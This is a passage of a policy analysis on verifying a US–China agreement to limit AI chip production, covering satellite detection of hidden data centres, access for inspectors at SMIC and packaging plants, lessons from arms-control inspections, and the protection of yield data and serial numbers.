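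The hidden chips would also have to run somewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kW each. At that power, the chips from a 1% error would fall just below the threshold. If each H100-equivalent drew 2 kW, the threshold would drop to 5,000 and the chips would be well above it.

The threshold is based on cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre can fit on about 2,000 m² but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. A 1 MW data centre can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW one fits in a 12-metre container.

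The main evidence comes from a test of Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller sites, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. This is encouraging, but a program can get a perfect score in a small test by chance. If the sample had included 20 large sites, for example, a program that misses one in seven would still have about a 5% chance of finding them all.

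Searching a whole country is also harder than recognising sites that researchers have already identified. If the program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million large buildings would produce a thousand false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies might do better. Nobody appears to have published a similar test for chip plants, so the odds of detecting one are unknown.

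China could also split the hidden chips across several sites. Even at 2 kW each, 44,000 H100-equivalents would fit into nine sites of just under 10 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, so smaller sites would resemble many more existing data centres. Splitting the chips would make large training runs slower and more difficult, but it would matter less for running finished models.

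A single large site could be hidden too. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a data centre would stand out much less in a large factory than in a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out if a government actively conceals its facilities. The number of chips in a 5% or 10% error would fall within that range.

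The closest thing to an overall estimate of detection odds comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before the United States got unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts a year before an agreement and that the United States monitors competently. Those shares would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. The estimate covers diverted chips, not secret plants, and the group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects.

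All of this assumes that China would need to hide the data centre. If an agreement limited only production, China could put the extra chips in an ordinary data centre. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, can supply up to 286 MW to its computing equipment, according to Cottier and Bye (2026) in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They could measure the campus from satellite images, but they needed Huawei's documents to infer that much of it was probably for AI. The chips missed through a 5% counting error would take up less than a third of its capacity, and satellite images could not distinguish them from declared chips. Inspectors would have to go inside and check serial numbers.

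## What access inspectors could get, from proposals and past inspections

China would have to agree to let those inspectors in, and no government appears to have let a rival count chips inside its plants. The best guides to what China might accept are researchers' proposals for AI agreements and past inspections of missile factories, chemical plants and Chinese companies that import American technology.

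### What the proposals ask for

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker) adapts methods from nuclear treaties to chip plants. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten ways to check compliance, and Scher and Thiergart catalogue many more. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) analyses several possible agreements. According to a summary of the same title by IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed, it makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics so that its conclusions are more robust. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead.

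The table compares what the proposals would have inspectors do at a chip plant. The entry for Harack and colleagues comes from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals.

| Proposal | Checks at chip plants | Limit on output | Assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baker | Watch the gates, fit instruments to machines, check purchases and building plans | None | Cutting-edge plants with a few central suppliers |
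| Wasil and colleagues | Estimate capacity from floor area and lithography machines, and sample chips | None | Extreme-ultraviolet machines mark out advanced plants |
| Scher and Thiergart | Test claimed capacity with cameras, staff interviews and stock audits | None | Fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips |
| Harack and colleagues | Inspect plants and track production | None listed | Pessimistic about technology and politics |
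| Scher and colleagues | Monitor every stage from memory and processor fabrication to assembly | Optional annual cap | A narrow chain that depends on TSMC and ASML |

China's own supply chain barely features in these assumptions. Scher and colleagues mention it in one sentence, as a caveat to their claim that the industry is easy to monitor. Scher and Thiergart do consider a US–China agreement, but they also rely on tracking extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which SMIC doesn't have.

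That gap makes some of the methods much weaker. Wasil and colleagues propose judging what a plant can make by looking for extreme-ultraviolet machines, but SMIC has none and can still make advanced chips. They also propose counting lithography machines to estimate a plant's maximum output, but that maximum would be very high. At the rate assumed earlier for a secret plant, eight machines could process 20,000 wafers a month, enough for about 5.5 million Ascend 950s a year. That is nearly four times the 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

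The proposals also give little detail on how to enforce a production cap. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, three of the eight include inspections of chip plants and two include production caps, but none includes both. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* does suggest using inspections to check maximum output, but doesn't explain how. The draft treaty leaves its methods for chip plants to a future annex. It is much more specific about data centres, for which governments would update a register of chips at least every 90 days.

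Article VI of the draft gives the host a strong reason to cooperate. If monitors couldn't track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until an international technical body declared the tracking adequate. The United States and China could each veto that body's decisions, so Washington could keep a Chinese plant from resuming AI chip production until it was satisfied, and Beijing could do the same to a TSMC plant.

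The draft gives inspectors weaker access to suspected sites. A short-notice visit to such a site, called a challenge inspection, needs approval from an executive council. The council initially consists of the United States and China and makes these decisions by consensus, so Beijing could apparently block a visit to its own plant.

### What past inspectors could see

Four past or current arrangements resemble parts of what these proposals require.

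| Arrangement | What inspectors checked | How often | What the host could protect | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF Treaty, Votkinsk and Magna, 1988–2001 | Vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile | Day and night | Almost everything inside the plant | In 1990 Soviet officials sent missiles out without letting Americans X-ray them |
| START I, including Votkinsk, 1994–2009 | Long-range missiles leaving assembly plants | Day and night | The production process | Monitoring ended with the treaty |
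| Chemical Weapons Convention, since 1997 | Declared chemical plants | Roughly 240 industrial inspections a year before the pandemic | Papers, computers and equipment unrelated to the check | Syria's declaration was incomplete, and no state has used a challenge inspection |
| US export checks in China, under a 2004 understanding | Imported American goods | Case by case | Anything unrelated to those goods | Chinese officials delayed visits |

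The American negotiators of the INF Treaty faced a problem much like that of monitoring SMIC, which makes both phone and AI chips. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and went on assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile with a similar first stage. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore lived next to the plant and checked what came out, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made motors for the banned Pershing II. Scher and colleagues note that the inspectors could weigh vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but could not enter the sites.

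Baker's scheme includes watching only a plant's exits because this protects the plant's secrets well. It works less well for chips than for missiles because chips are so small. The inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too short to hold a missile. At SMIC, a 25-wafer carrier the size of a small suitcase holds roughly 1,425 good Ascend 950 dies at the yields assumed here, enough for 570 chips. Inspectors would have to check every parcel and every worker's bag, and would see many other customers' products in the process.

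Exit-only counting is more practical at a packaging plant. Inspectors could X-ray sealed boxes and count the units inside without learning SMIC's yield. They would count about 4,100 Ascends a day if Epoch's total for 2026 is right, compared with tens of missiles a year at Votkinsk. The draft treaty would treat broken AI chips as working ones until its technical body certified their destruction, and the same rule would stop a plant from passing off good units as rejects.

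Russia began developing a missile banned by the INF Treaty after the treaty's factory inspections ended in 2001. The inspections probably wouldn't have caught the violation even if they had continued, because the missile was developed by a different company from the one inspected. According to Baker, the United States accused Russia about five years after development began, but likely discovered the violation before it gave Russia a substantial strategic advantage.

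### Letting inspectors in but covering the secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than the missile treaties, because its inspectors work inside commercial plants. They tour the site, agree on a plan with the host, examine the equipment and review the records. In challenge inspections, "managed access" rules let the host remove sensitive papers, cover displays, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose rooms at random rather than see them all. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove compliance another way.

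Low-resolution cameras would suit some checks at a chip plant well. An Ascend 950 die is about 20 millimetres across, while the finest wires on SMIC's N+3 process repeat every 32.5 nanometres. Inspectors could use a camera whose pixels each covered a tenth of a millimetre to count the dies on a wafer and tell them from phone processors. Each pixel would span about 3,000 of those wires, so the inspectors would learn almost nothing about how SMIC made the chips.

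Managed access would suit a halt in chip production much better than a cap, which requires counting. A chemical inspector often needs to show only that a plant isn't making a banned substance, and one well-chosen sample may be enough. To verify a cap on chips, inspectors would need production figures for the whole year, and a plant that withheld its records for even a few weeks would leave a gap.

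China is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention and has hosted its inspectors many times, so Beijing doesn't reject foreign inspection of industry on principle. It could also point out that the United States has limited inspections under the same treaty. American law allows the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, and the Senate made it a condition of ratification that no samples leave the country for analysis.

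The right to short-notice visits may also go unused. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can request special inspections of suspected nuclear sites, but Baker found that it rarely does so, and it didn't hold one in Syria after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there. Diplomats will avoid requesting inspections if each request amounts to an accusation. Giving inspectors a fixed number of visits a year to chip plants, with no stated reason needed, would be better. The New START nuclear treaty worked this way, allowing each side 18 inspections a year.

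### American officials inside Chinese companies

Wasil and colleagues cite the State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks that buyers of American arms are genuine. The programme is a poor guide to China because the United States bars China from buying American arms. The Commerce Department's checks on civilian technology are a closer precedent. American officials visit a Chinese buyer to confirm that an item is where it should be and is being used as promised. China's Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and sends its own staff with the Americans.

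In 2007 the Commerce Department named SMIC one of the first five "validated end-users" in China. These companies could import approved American equipment without a separate licence for each shipment, and in return they agreed to on-site reviews by American officials. The United States has since put SMIC on its Entity List.

The checks worked badly when Beijing had little reason to help. In February 2022 the Commerce Department put 33 Chinese organisations on its Unverified List because it could not confirm that they were genuine. That October it announced that it would move a company to the much harsher Entity List if the host government kept blocking a check. Cooperation improved, and in August 2023 the department took 27 Chinese organisations off the Unverified List.

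Similarly, China refused for more than a decade to let American audit inspectors examine the work of its accounting firms. It agreed in 2022, after Congress threatened to force Chinese companies off American stock exchanges. The inspectors read the files in Hong Kong, which suggests that China may accept access more readily if foreigners study the records away from the site.

In both cases, Chinese companies wanted something that the United States could take away. SMIC and Huawei are already under heavy restrictions, so Washington would probably have to offer them relief instead. Arranging visits in advance also gives the host time to prepare. If SMIC hid Ascend dies on a tenth of 8,000 phone wafers a month, about 4,800 illicit wafers would be on the line at any time. They would fill 192 carriers, which SMIC could truck away before the inspectors arrived, although some wafers would spoil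 if they waited too long between steps.

### What Beijing has said about inspection

Chinese officials do not appear to have said publicly whether they would admit foreign inspectors to a chip plant. Their positions on related subjects suggest they would first object to the terms. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes using "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain. Beijing would probably want any limit on its chips to come with relief from American export controls.

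China has also resisted nuclear limits while its arsenal is much smaller than America's. In 2020 Fu Cong, then its senior arms control official, said China would happily join US–Russian talks if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's size. During negotiations on the nuclear test ban, China pushed to make on-site inspections hard to approve, and the final text requires 30 of 51 council members to approve each one. In 2024 China suspended arms control talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan, so an unrelated dispute could easily interrupt inspectors' access to a chip plant.

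Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University, has argued that uncertainty about the size of China's small nuclear force helps protect it from attack. Uncertainty about chip production may help Beijing by making Washington less likely to tighten export controls. American officials reportedly allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China partly because they believed Huawei could soon make a few million comparable chips. If an honest declaration showed a much lower figure, Washington might conclude that its controls were working and tighten them.

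### Yield as a secret

Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis, but these could decide how much access inspectors get. SMIC's yields and machine records would be valuable to its competitors and to the officials who write American export controls. If the records showed that most Ascend dies failed at one etching step, Washington would know which machine or spare part to restrict next. It could promise not to use the information this way, but China could not check what had prompted a new rule.

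Governments have shared very sensitive technical data before. Under START I, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to play it back. But each side got similar data in return, and neither was trying to stop the other from buying parts. China would get much less from an agreement that covered only its own plants.

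Reporting totals instead of detailed records wouldn't fully protect the yield either. If inspectors knew that 2,700 Ascend wafers had entered the line in a month and 154,000 good dies had come out, they could divide the dies by the 386,000 die sites on those wafers and get a yield of 40%. One solution is to enter both counts into a sealed computer that reports the number of good dies and whether the accounts balance, but not the number of wafers. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar arrangement, in which a trusted AI system analyzes sensitive data and releases only a harmless result.

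This is close to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's ideal scheme, which would prove compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make this possible. The two governments would still have to trust the device. China would worry that it was sending out more than the agreed result, and the United States would worry that SMIC had tampered with it. The chips inside it would be suspect too. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ways to prove that nobody had altered a chip during design or manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection.

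Simpler instruments have a much better record. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Inspectors could similarly put a counter at the entrance to a wafer line or a seal on a store of dies. They could bring several identical instruments and let China choose one at random to take apart, so that anyone who hid a transmitter in one would risk being caught. Seals and counters would keep most of SMIC's process secret, but inspectors couldn't use them to check whether a rejected die was faulty.

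Baker also suggests that data centres and chip stores hold chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, so that inspectors always have enough to sample. This would reduce the number of people on site. The IAEA uses a related method called a mailbox declaration, in which a plant submits its figures regularly and inspectors arrive at random to check them. A packaging plant could file its count each evening and hold the units for three days. If inspectors made 50 unannounced visits a year and each covered three days' production, they could check about 40% of the output without being stationed at the plant.

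### Immunity for smuggled parts

An honest declaration could expose Huawei and its suppliers to prosecution and new export restrictions. It would have to include any TSMC dies that Huawei still has from the Sophgo orders and any smuggled memory. Deliberate violations of American export controls can carry up to 20 years in prison, and some of the people involved may live in places where the authorities would arrest them. A full list of advanced plants could also confirm links that Huawei denies, giving Washington new companies to add to its Entity List.

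The obvious remedy is for American officials to agree not to prosecute anyone or sanction any company on the basis of what China declares. Without this immunity, Huawei would be likely to hide the smuggled parts already in China. As in the earlier example, 400,000 undeclared dies with matching memory could become 160,000 chips that inspectors knew nothing about. Immunity would reward smuggling to some extent, and critics in Congress would object to it for that reason.

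The promise would need to cover prosecution outside the United States. Singapore, for example, charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and an American promise wouldn't bind its courts. The promise would also need a cut-off date, since an open-ended offer would encourage smugglers to bring in as much as possible before the agreement began. Negotiators could limit immunity to parts made before the talks started, and inspectors could check the manufacturing dates against factory records.

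Inspectors can count parts without knowing who sold them, but serial numbers could reveal the sellers. Samsung could look up the original buyer of a memory stack, and investigators could trace later sales from there. To prevent this, a third party could replace each serial number with a code, using a secret key that neither government held. Inspectors would still notice if the same stack appeared twice, but they couldn't trace it to a dealer. If the key leaked, every part in the register would become traceable, and that risk may be enough to make Huawei hold some parts back.

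### Who would inspect, and what China would see

Neutral inspectors might make this easier to accept, but China would have reason to doubt their neutrality. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that the United States had used the UN inspection mission in Iraq to gather intelligence. Suitable inspectors are also scarce, because anyone who can read a chip plant's records has probably worked for SMIC, one of its competitors or a company that sells it machines. For sensitive work in data centres, Scher and Thiergart suggest inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country. That would slow leaks, but the inspectors would eventually go home with what they had learned.

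China would also expect to inspect the other side's production, much of which isn't in the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors mainly in Taiwan, and SK Hynix and Samsung supply much of the memory from South Korea, so the United States can't grant access to those plants on its own. The stakes would also be unequal. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will ship about 26 times as much computing power in 2026 as Huawei makes, so a count of American-designed chips would cover far more of the world's supply than a count of Chinese ones. But Chinese inspectors at TSMC could learn how to make better chips than SMIC can, while TSMC has much less to learn from SMIC.

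Taiwan's status adds a difficulty, because Beijing would not want to treat it as a separate party. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in Taiwan's agreement with the IAEA and the United States, which lets the agency inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar arrangement could put international inspectors in TSMC's plants without requiring Beijing to recognise Taiwan as a state. TSMC and South Korea's memory makers would still want to keep Chinese nationals off the inspection teams, and China could then insist on keeping Americans off teams at SMIC.

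Access could also depend on what else the agreement demanded. The draft treaty restricts chip production and research into better chip manufacturing and design. SMIC's best process is well behind the one Nvidia uses, so a freeze would preserve a large American lead. China might accept inspections to enforce an equal limit but refuse them in a deal that kept it permanently behind.

An agreement could start with limited access and expand it later. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, and inspections under the non-proliferation system began with research reactors before spreading to all of a country's nuclear facilities. A first chip agreement could begin with sealed stocks, a register of lithography machines and counts at the exits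 of packaging plants, with similar access to plants on the American side. Both governments would then have some experience of protecting secrets during inspections before inspectors asked for SMIC's yield records, the request China is likely to resist most.
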